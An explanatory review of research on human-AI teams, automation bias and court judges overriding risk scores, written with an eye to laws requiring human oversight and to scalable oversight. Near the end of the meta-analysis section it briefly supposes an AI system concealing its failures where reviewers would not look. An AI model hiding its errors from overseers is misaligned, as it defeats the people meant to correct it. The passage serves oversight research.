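# What the evidence on human-AI teams means for legally required human oversight and AI-assisted supervision

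## What human oversight is for and how a human-AI team is measured

Human oversight is a person's ability to monitor an AI system and to correct, override or stop it, whether or not that person takes part in every decision. A reviewer overrides the system by replacing its output with a different decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls oversight "the safeguard every regime relies on". The rationale for oversight is that a person can catch some of the machine's mistakes, so the two together should decide better than the machine alone.

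*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI help did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, did better alone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), lists the belief that "systems combining human and machine work better" as a flawed assumption.

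Much law and safety planning still depends on that belief. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions, meaning decisions with legal or similarly significant effects in which no human had a meaningful part. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, the categories of system that carry the Act's strictest duties. In AI safety research, scalable oversight (which Google DeepMind calls "amplified oversight") covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided, usually by giving those people AI help.

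Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop, who must act before anything takes effect, from a human on the loop, who can step in to change or stop a system that runs by default. They think the wording of Article 22 most naturally calls for a human in the loop, and that Article 14 calls for a human on the loop who is prepared to intervene. On their account, a clerk who must click "approve" on every file but never forms a view of any is in the loop but does not provide oversight.

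Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. The first is handover, in which the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Confidence-based routing is a planned version of handover in which the organisation accepts the AI's high-confidence answers and sends the remaining cases to people. The second is error detection, which is harder because the person must recognise a bad output that looks like any other. The third is synergy, which is the subject of most of the experimental dispute.

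### Synergy, augmentation and Hedges' g

Human-AI synergy means that the team performs better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Negative synergy means that the team performs worse than the better of the two. Human augmentation is a weaker standard. It means that the team performs better than the human alone, even if the AI alone would do better.

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, participants had to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. Participants alone were right 55% of the time, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Participants who saw the AI's prediction were right 69% of the time. They were 14 percentage points more accurate than participants alone (augmentation) but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone (negative synergy). A study that reported only the first comparison would make the human-AI team look successful.

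Which comparison matters depends on who will use it. Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation is a useful measure where full automation cannot happen for legal, ethical or safety reasons. A hospital that is not allowed to let the machine decide alone gains little from learning that the machine alone would have done better, but a legislature still deciding whether to impose such a rule needs to know how well the machine performs alone.

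Researchers use Hedges' *g* to pool experiments that score diagnoses, forecasts and essays on different scales. It is the difference between two groups' average results, divided by their pooled standard deviation and then shrunk slightly to correct for small samples. If people working alone average 66 points on a test, people with AI help average 70, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 8, the difference is half a standard deviation and *g* is about 0.5. With 20 people in each group, the small-sample correction lowers the result by only about 2%. By convention, a *g* of about 0.2 is small and about 0.5 is medium. To measure synergy, researchers compare the human-AI team with whichever partner did better alone on average, while for augmentation they always compare it with the human alone.

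### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

A reviewer can rely on AI too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting AI output that is wrong and underreliance as rejecting AI output that is right. It uses "appropriate reliance" only when people can tell right output from wrong and act on the difference. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the distinction to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation.

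Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output when other available information shows that it is wrong. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines in settings such as aviation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that imperfect decision aids lead people to make both errors of omission (missing a problem the aid failed to flag) and errors of commission (acting on the aid's bad advice). Their explanation centers on attention. Complacency, a closely related failure to keep checking the machine, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

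According to the 2010 review, automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. The review covers the decision aids of its time, so it doesn't show how often a doctor or a benefits officer will accept a current model's mistake. But it is a reason to doubt that a warning and a training course will be enough to prevent such errors.

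### When a reviewer improves on the AI

Simple arithmetic shows what a reviewer has to achieve. Suppose the AI decides first, and the reviewer then accepts or overrides its decision. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the reviewer overrides.

The AI is right in a share *a* of all cases, and the reviewer leaves a fraction 1 − *w* of those intact. It is wrong in the remaining 1 − *a*, of which the reviewer repairs a fraction *c*. Adding the two gives

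team accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

The reviewer's net contribution is the team's score minus *a*, the score of the AI alone, which equals (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*. Review therefore helps only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, meaning (1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 cases from each of three AI systems, correcting 40% of each system's errors and changing 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Those rates suggest a fairly careful reviewer.

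| AI accuracy | AI errors | Errors the reviewer fixes | Errors the reviewer makes | Team accuracy | *c* must exceed *w* by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 160 | 30 | 73.0% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 89.5% | 9 |
| 98% | 20 | 8 | 49 | 93.9% | 49 |

With the 60% system, the reviewer raises accuracy by 13 percentage points over the AI alone. With the 90% system, the same person, working just as well, slightly lowers it. Rearranging the condition to *c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*) gives the last column. The required ratio rises with the AI's accuracy, and steeply as accuracy nears 100%. At 90%, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correctly override a given wrong answer as to wrongly override a given right one. This reviewer's ratio is eight, so they stop being useful once the AI's accuracy passes about 89%.

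When a machine is very inaccurate, almost any human reviewer helps. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud and begin garnishing their wages with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. When a human reviewer had taken part, 44% were still wrong. The cases were not randomly assigned, so the reviewers may not account for the whole difference, but its direction matches what the formula predicts for such an inaccurate machine.

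The formula also separates overreliance, which lowers *c*, from underreliance, which is *w*. A reviewer who accepts everything has *c* = 0 and *w* = 0, so the team scores the same as the AI. Overreliance alone can therefore make a reviewer useless, but the team can score below the AI only if people reject right answers. In the hotel-review experiment, for every 1,000 reviews, people must have changed about 40 more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. When the human is more accurate than the AI, overreliance can make the team less accurate than the human alone. A person who would have been right 90% of the time, but always defers to a system that is right 60% of the time, loses 30 percentage points.

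Measured values of *c* and *w* are scarce. *EduPanel* (2026), an evaluation of an AI system that rates teaching videos, comes close to providing them. Experts flagged 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and 10% of the correct outputs. If every flag had led to an override, and every override of a planted error had been correct, the experts would have improved on any system less than about 81% accurate. But flagging an error is a separate step from correcting it, and *c* counts only corrections. The experts revised their own ratings in only 21% of the instances with a planted error, against 17% of those with a correct output.

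A high *c* does not guarantee better accuracy either. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested AI reviewers in place of people. One language model answered questions, a reviewing model accepted or rejected each answer, and the first model revised the rejected ones. Models reviewing their own work detected the most errors but brought no significant gain, because they also rejected 35% of the answers that were already right. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but brought the only significant improvement. It needed 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review. Self-review did little harm only because the answering model kept its original answer in 15 of 18 false rejections. If it had changed its answer in all 18, accuracy would have fallen below the level without review. This safeguard is missing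 when a human reviewer has the final word, because the model cannot keep an answer the reviewer has rejected.

Some theoretical work leaves *w* out. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a reviewer who detects and corrects the AI's errors with a probability that rises with effort, and who never changes a right answer to a wrong one. With *w* set to zero, the formula above gives a team accuracy of *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*, which cannot be lower than *a*. This simplification is reasonable for studying pay, the paper's subject, but the model cannot show whether review improves decisions because it assumes that review never makes them less accurate.

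The paper's result on pay matters here because *c* is unlikely to stay constant as *a* rises. If payment depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of getting a reviewer to make any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. The result generalises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument that motivating people to watch modern systems becomes harder and more expensive because those systems fail rarely and unpredictably. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a related conclusion by considering what people believe about the AI's ability. In their model, a better AI always improves the team if people judge its ability correctly. If people overrate it, they cut their own effort so much that, over some range, a more capable AI produces a worse result.

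These mathematical models involve no actual reviewers. A more deferential reviewer may also spoil fewer right answers, so that *w* falls along with *c*. Only experiments can show whether the ratio between them gets better or worse as AI improves.

### What accuracy leaves out

The formula weights all errors equally, but a small difference in how harmful they are can reverse its conclusion. With the 90% system above, the reviewer fixes 40 errors and makes 45. The review is still worth having if the errors fixed are on average just over an eighth more harmful than the errors made.

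One reason Vaccaro and colleagues give for keeping people involved, even where the AI is more accurate on average, is to prevent rare but very costly errors. They also mention systems that do not align with human values, and guarding against a system with the wrong aims is a central concern of scalable oversight. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind for a human in the loop, of which correcting the system's errors and biases is only one. The person may also be there to act as a backstop when the system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or bear the liability when it goes wrong. The remaining roles are to slow the process down, stand in for human values, link the system to its users, and preserve a job. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) also grounds oversight in dignity, and couples it with a right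 to an explanation and a chance to contest the decision. Crootof and colleagues note that a regulator with one of these aims may want a person in the loop regardless of the effect on performance.

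## The meta-analyses that found human-AI teams fall short of the better partner

The broadest evidence on how well human-AI teams perform comes from two meta-analyses by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, from 2024 and October 2026. A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect, then examines which features of the experiments go with larger or smaller effects. The second meta-analysis confirmed the first's finding that, on average, human-AI teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, did better alone. Critics reply that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong.

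### What the 2024 meta-analysis measured

For the 2024 paper, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in which people worked on a task with an AI system. They kept only peer-reviewed papers in English that reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. Many studies of AI assistance don't qualify because they never report how the AI performs alone. Requiring all three scores also excludes tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone.

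The 74 papers described 106 experiments, which gave 370 effect sizes because many experiments compared several versions of AI help or scored performance in more than one way. Results from the same experiment tend to be similar, so the statistical model grouped them by experiment instead of treating them as 370 independent findings.

On average, the teams did worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). On a test with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average team would score about 2 points below the better partner and 5 points above people alone.

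The negative result does not depend on any single study. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out one effect size, experiment or paper at a time, the average stayed between −0.28 and −0.19. They found signs of publication bias in the results on augmentation, though not in those on synergy, so the true benefit to people is probably somewhat smaller than 0.64.

The paper's supplement contains two further comparisons. Teams beat the *worse* partner by a wide margin (*g* = 1.14), so the typical team performed somewhere between its two members. Teams also did slightly better than the AI alone (*g* = 0.30), although the interval, −0.03 to 0.62, includes zero. The second comparison matters most to an organisation that already has an AI system and is considering adding a human reviewer. Across all the experiments, adding a person did not measurably reduce performance. But that average combines experiments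 in which the AI was the weaker partner with ones in which it was the stronger, and results differed greatly between the two groups.

### Who does better alone

The AI alone did better than the people alone in 249 of the 370 effect sizes, and in those cases the teams fell well short of the AI (*g* = −0.54). In the other 121, the people alone did better than the AI, and the teams beat both partners (*g* = 0.46). The overall figure of −0.23 therefore partly reflects which experiments researchers chose to run. If two-thirds of them had used an AI weaker than the participants, the average might well have been positive.

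In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a human made the final choice after seeing the AI's input. They suggest that people who are good at a task may also be good at judging when the AI is wrong, a judgment that people who are bad at the task cannot make. Another possible explanation is that people split the difference between their own view and the AI's, in which case a team could never beat its better member.

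Their illustration, the hotel-review experiment, comes from Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*. The study used the same design for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, naming bird species and labelling satellite images. The "AI" was a set of prepared answers, which let the researchers fix its accuracy. Each participant judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 items from one difficult group and 1 of 5 from another, or 73% overall, although the researchers told participants it was 90% accurate. Some participants also saw a note on each difficult item giving the AI's accuracy on items of that kind.

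On the hotel review task, where people were less accurate than the AI, the team scored 69% and the AI alone scored 73%. On the bird task, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, better than either partner. By the override formula, a reviewer can improve on an AI that is right 73% of the time only if they are about 2.75 times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to change a given right answer to a wrong one. Only the bird group met that ratio.

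Both team scores come from participants who saw the notes, and the notes worked differently in the two tasks. On hotel reviews, they did not help people catch the AI's errors. Accuracy on the difficult items stayed about the same, and most of the gain came from people following the AI more often on ordinary items. On birds, participants who saw the AI's answers without notes were worse at telling two woodpecker species apart than participants with no AI. Those who also saw the notes were not. So people who could do the task still deferred to the AI's wrong answers when they had not been told where it was weak.

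The satellite task fits the explanation less well. People alone were right about 90% of the time, far more often than the AI, yet the teams did no better than people alone. People who start at 90% have less room to improve, and that may fully explain the result. Each condition also had only about 25 participants, and even the bird team's gain over people alone could plausibly be anything from zero to 16 points. The pooled split is much firmer evidence than this one experiment, but synergy is not guaranteed when people are the stronger partner.

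### Decisions, creative work and expertise

Results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. On decision tasks, where participants chose among options or gave a number, teams did worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.27). On creation tasks, which call for an open-ended response such as a piece of writing, teams did better on average (*g* = 0.19). But only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and the interval includes zero (−0.09 to 0.48), so the data do not establish that teams outperform the better partner on these tasks.

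Vaccaro and colleagues think human-AI teams may do better at creative work because it combines parts that need human insight with routine work that an AI does well. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between their own answer and the AI's. Reviewing a machine's decision is this second kind of work. The shortfall was even larger (*g* = −0.53) when there were only two possible answers, such as granting or refusing an application.

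Some commonly proposed remedies made no detectable difference to synergy. Teams did about as badly when the AI explained its answer as when it did not, and showing the AI's confidence did not reliably help. Expertise by itself made no difference either. The pooled result was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, although experts are more likely to be the stronger partner, which does matter.

The average result rose with year of publication, from −0.56 for papers from 2020 and −0.47 for 2021 to 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, notes that the 2022–23 studies show no overall effect. A reader in 2024 could reasonably have hoped that researchers were learning to design better teams and that the gap would soon close.

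### The 2026 update on generative AI

The newer meta-analysis gives little support to that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI, meaning systems such as large language models that produce text, images or code. They excluded simple predictive models and simulated AI like the prepared answers in the bird experiment. Almost none of the studies were in the earlier meta-analysis. Papers still had to report results for the human alone and the team, but no longer for the AI alone.

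| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation (*g*, 95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy (*g*, 95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |

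The second meta-analysis has much more data on augmentation than the first, but less on synergy. Fewer than one in ten of its effect sizes come with a score for the AI alone, and these come from 54 of its 451 experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone acknowledge that researchers who test the AI alone may study different tasks from those who don't. When they removed eight outlying experiments, the synergy figure moved from −0.35 to −0.20 but stayed clearly negative. The intervals of the two meta-analyses overlap, so there is no good evidence that teams have got worse. Peer review takes time and the 2026 analysis leaves out preprints, so many of the models in it are probably well behind those now in use.

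AI agents did nearly all the work of this review. The researchers began with 1,759 records in June 2026. An agent followed citations in both directions from every qualifying paper, which brought the total to 15,495. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screened titles and abstracts and passed 2,403. Another, built on GPT-6 Astra, read the papers, accepted 420 and extracted the numbers. The process repeats on a schedule, so the public figures will change as new studies appear.

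The three researchers checked this process on only 30 papers at each of three stages (screening, full-text review and extraction), and they treat this as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. They also had an agent built on a different company's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, draw and check its own samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. But even if a sample of 30 papers contains no errors, up to about one in ten of all the papers could, and two models may miss the same errors. A fair number of such errors could leave the augmentation figure much the same. The synergy figure is more sensitive to them because it is based on only 54 experiments.

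*AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI when the AI was better than they were (*p* = 0.007). This result concerns augmentation, not synergy, so it does not repeat the 2024 split between stronger and weaker partners. The 2024 data also showed more augmentation where the AI was stronger (0.74) than where the human was (0.40). It makes sense that a better adviser helps more, but this does not show that the person improves on the AI. In the 2024 data, the team did worse than the AI alone in the same cases where people gained most.

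The other notable result is that experiments showed more synergy when they included some division of labour, with the person and the AI handling different parts of a job (*p* = 0.031). The 2024 data had pointed the same way, but the average effect of 0.22 came from only four effect sizes in three experiments and was not statistically significant. In one of the three, a model labelled the images for which its confidence was higher than its estimate of a person's, and people labelled the rest. The combination was right 84% of the time, against 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In another, people edited summaries drafted by an AI, and the results scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 that people achieved on their own.

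The 2026 comparison is exploratory. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide labour may differ from the others in several ways. The *p*-value of 0.031 is therefore a reason to run controlled experiments on division of labour, but weak grounds for requiring it in a rule.

### Did participants have a chance to learn?

The main objection to the pessimistic reading is that most participants worked only briefly with an unfamiliar AI and never found out how they had done. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded how each experiment treated its participants. The typical experiment had a single session with no practice, and the median number of items was 30. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave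 outcome feedback, which shows participants the correct answers as they go along.

Experiments with feedback had an average synergy of 0.12, against −0.17 for those without. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with a *g* of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that explanations mainly help people who can find out how reliable the AI is. People who never learn the right answer may just find a fluent explanation convincing. This would also explain why the original analysis, which averaged over experiments with and without feedback, found no apparent benefit from explanations.

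The idea that feedback helps human-AI teams is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The estimate of 0.30 rests on only 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways that helped. Berger and colleagues added the features coded in the 2024 meta-analysis to their model, and the direction of the result held in all 12 versions, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The 2026 meta-analysis found that explanations were associated with greater augmentation, but reported no such gain for synergy.

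Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies with records of individual trials. Participants gradually came to agree with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. Such learning would shrink the shortfall, because following a better AI more closely brings a person's score nearer to the AI's. To exceed the AI's score, people also have to learn which of its answers to reject.

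How much the objection matters for real oversight depends on whether reviewers learn how their cases turned out. A benefits officer who wrongly refuses a claim may hear of it months later, on appeal, or never. Berger and colleagues note that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning. If they are right, the pooled averages understate how well human-AI teams do in jobs with quick, accurate feedback, but may be a fair guide to the many jobs without it.

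### Could an ideal reasoner have done better?

A second criticism is that participants may have lacked the information needed to identify the best choice. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers can blame a poor decision on human bias only if a perfectly rational person, given the same information, could have identified the best choice. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Researchers drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions in 39 of them, but in only 10 of those 39 did they give participants enough information, in at least one condition, for a perfectly rational person to identify the best choice.

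Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined experiment on booking flights. Participants see a flight's details and an AI's prediction of whether it will be late. They know that the AI is 80% accurate and that they lose 50 cents for each wrong booking decision, but nobody tells them how often flights are late.

A participant who ignores the AI's warning that a flight will be late could be making a mistake or reasoning well, depending on the share of flights that are late, which participants were never told. Suppose, for simplicity, that the AI is 80% accurate on late and punctual flights alike. If half of all flights are late, a prediction of "late" is right 80% of the time, and a sensible person follows it. If only one flight in ten is late, then out of 100 flights the AI correctly flags 8 of the 10 late ones and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 punctual ones. A prediction of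 "late" is then right only 8 times out of 26, or 31% of the time, and a sensible person with no other information books the flight anyway.

The criticism casts doubt less on the size of the shortfall than on the explanation that people are by nature bad at knowing when to trust a machine. Hullman and colleagues accept that a well-run randomised experiment can show that one arrangement produced more accurate decisions than another, whatever participants knew. The negative averages therefore still describe how teams performed under the conditions researchers created. The 46 studies also come from a separate survey of the field and only partly overlap with the 74 papers in the meta-analysis, so the figure of 10 in 39 does not apply directly to those papers.

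This is fairly encouraging for anyone designing oversight. An organisation can tell its reviewers how common each outcome is, how often the AI is wrong on each kind of case, and which mistakes do the most harm. The bird experiment suggests that such information sometimes helps.

### What the averages can tell lawmakers and safety researchers

Like legally mandated review, the 2024 experiments nearly always gave a person the final decision. Lawmakers can conclude from them that a human final decision does not reliably improve on a good AI, and that it has usually lowered average accuracy on tasks where the AI is better than the person. They can also conclude that review by people who are better than the AI tends to help. A rule that requires the same review everywhere will therefore improve accuracy in some places and reduce it in others.

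It is hard to predict where a team will beat its better partner, because the results vary enormously. For synergy, *I*², the share of variation between results that goes beyond sampling noise, was 97.7% in the 2024 meta-analysis and 93.8% in the 2026 one. In the 2024 data, on decision tasks scored by accuracy, teams beat their better partner in 140 of 315 comparisons, or 44%. The estimated true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average effect of −0.23. A lawmaker can infer very little about a particular benefits office or court from that average alone. Testing the people alone, the AI alone and the team on that institution's own cases would be far more informative.

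The experiments also differ from real oversight, as Berger and colleagues' coding shows. All 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online settings in which participants had no second task. Competing tasks are the condition under which people stop checking a machine, so the experiments may overstate how well human reviewers perform. Only 2 of the 370 came from setups where the system carried out its own decision unless the participant vetoed it. The pooled evidence is therefore mostly about people who decide each case with an AI's advice, and hardly at all about a human on the loop, who steps in only when something goes wrong.

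Average accuracy is also a poor guide to rare disasters. An anonymous referee raised this point about the first draft of the 2024 paper, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that people stay involved in bail decisions and radiology because of worries about errors in unusual cases, and that an error rate of even 0.1% can cripple a software system. Vaccaro and colleagues responded by recommending that future studies weight errors by their severity, but their own pooled figures remained averages. Experiments of this size could hardly have captured rare failures, because if an AI fails badly once in 1,000 cases, a participant who sees 30 cases has about a 3% chance of encountering at least one.

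The referee assumed that human supervision protects against rare errors, but there is reason to doubt that as well. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a well-established finding from visual search: the rarer a target is, the more likely people are to miss it. Airport security officers and trained radiologists show the effect, and most attempts to reduce it have had little success. *The message matters* cites the same effect as one cause of missed cancers in breast screening. Looking for a weapon in an X-ray image is different from checking an AI's reasoning, but the finding gives little support to the idea that people are most useful when failures are rare. *Confirmation bias* summarises a 2021 experiment that doesn't support the idea either, since people working with an AI on cases unlike its training data did no better than the AI alone.

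Using the better partner as the baseline poses a further problem for safety researchers. Scalable oversight is meant for AI systems that outperform their supervisors, and the 2024 teams did worst relative to the AI when the AI was the stronger partner. Yet the AI cannot simply be left to judge alone when its own trustworthiness is in question. For oversight, it matters more whether AI help makes the human a better judge, and on ordinary tasks it usually does. Gaube and colleagues include spotting malicious manipulation among an overseer's tasks, alongside detecting inaccurate output. In the bird experiment, the prepared answers were wrong on fixed groups of items, and a short note was enough to identify those groups. A system that concealed its failures could place them where the reviewer had no reason to look, and a reviewer's success with ordinary mistakes cannot be used to estimate how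 many concealed failures they would catch.

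## Judges and officials who review risk scores

Courts and public agencies already use the arrangement that most of the pooled experiments imitate, in which software gives advice and an official decides. Evidence from these settings is valuable because the officials are experienced and their mistakes have consequences. But a real official's mistakes are harder to identify than a laboratory participant's.

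### The outcomes that nobody sees

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the person before trial, often after seeing a risk score based on age and criminal record. The judge can err by releasing someone who then misses court or commits a new crime, or by jailing someone who would have done neither. Researchers can't identify the second kind of error because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released. This is the selective-labels problem, in which the decision that researchers want to evaluate also determines which outcomes they can see.

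Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, and 70 people are on both lists. Of the judge's 80, 12 (15%) miss court or commit a crime, including 9 of the shared 70. The judge jailed the other 10 people on the algorithm's list, so no one knows what they would have done if released. If none of them would have missed court or committed a crime, the algorithm's misconduct rate is 9 in 80, or 11%. If all of them would have, it is 19 in 80, or 24%. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied best-case and worst-case assumptions like these to real judges and found that the share who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

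### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in one large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020, making use of how the city assigned judges to cases. Each judge saw a report with scores for the risk of missing court and of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 12% of the cases where the algorithm recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

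A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if they are good at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 85% of defendants with what would have happened had the city released the 85% with the lowest scores. A judge who overrode the algorithm only to release more or fewer people would match it on this test, so a judge who did worse must have been choosing the wrong people to release.

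Angelova and colleagues still needed to know how the defendants whom judges jailed would have behaved if released. Judges worked in shifts, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random, and each judge saw a similar mix of people. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released was close to the true rate for that whole group. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges, extended the line to a release rate of 100%, and repeated this for a range of score cutoffs.

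An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The estimated share of judges who did worse was 91% when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 95% when they compared judges with a more sophisticated algorithm.

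They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This finding is much less certain, because its standard error is 14 points and the true share could plausibly be below half. Misconduct among released defendants was 15.9%, and the estimated rate if the city had released everyone is 14.7%. These figures imply that the people whom judges kept in jail would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%. However, the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, so it may not really differ from 15.9%.

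### What set the better judges apart

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify them exactly, so Angelova and colleagues compared a group that had probably done better with a group that had very probably done worse. The stronger group had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the algorithm's on average, and the weaker group had rates 3.5 points above.

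The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the algorithm's inputs. To find out where the two groups differed, the researchers trained a model for each group to predict its decisions from those inputs alone. The stronger judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The stronger judges must therefore have made good use of information that the algorithm did not have.

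The report contained some of that information, including details of the charge, the defendant's address and a pretrial officer's notes on matters such as a threat to a witness. Weaker judges were more likely than stronger ones to jail people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They gave less weight than stronger judges did to the officer's warnings, which did predict misconduct. They also overreacted to shocking cases. After a hearing for someone accused of a killing or another serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed.

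Better prediction may explain only part of the stronger judges' advantage. They were 9 percentage points more likely than weaker judges to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. Weaker judges relied more on cash bail. If treatment and supervision reduce misconduct, some of that advantage came from helping defendants, which an algorithm that only sorts people by risk cannot do.

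Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not detectably predict which judges were in the stronger group, though former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. Past performance was more informative, since how a judge compared with the algorithm in the first half of their cases predicted how they compared in the second. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cautions that 62 judges is a small sample, so the evidence on which judges override the algorithm well is only suggestive.

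Greater public scrutiny doesn't seem to improve weak judges' decisions. A follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed. One explanation is that judges use recommendations partly to protect themselves from blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright interprets this to mean that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision.

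### A randomised trial of a pretrial score

The strongest evidence on the other side is a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025). Dozens of American jurisdictions use this score, which is based on age and criminal history. In each of 1,891 first-arrest cases, the trial randomised whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation before choosing between cash bail and release without payment. The researchers counted bail as unnecessary if the person would not have been rearrested after release without payment.

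Randomisation gets around the selective-labels problem when comparing judges who saw the score with judges who didn't. In either group,

unnecessary bail = people who would have stayed out of trouble − people released who did stay out of trouble.

Nobody can observe the first quantity on the right, but because the groups were formed at random, it is the same in both on average and cancels when one group is subtracted from the other. Court records show the second quantity. The trial can therefore show whether the score reduced unnecessary bail, but not how much unnecessary bail there was.

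Showing judges the score did not significantly change the accuracy of their decisions. They agreed with the score in about 75% of cases when they saw it and 70% when they did not, but they made about as many errors of each kind either way. Even the best rule found in the study for when to show judges the score would have cut the error rate by only about one percentage point.

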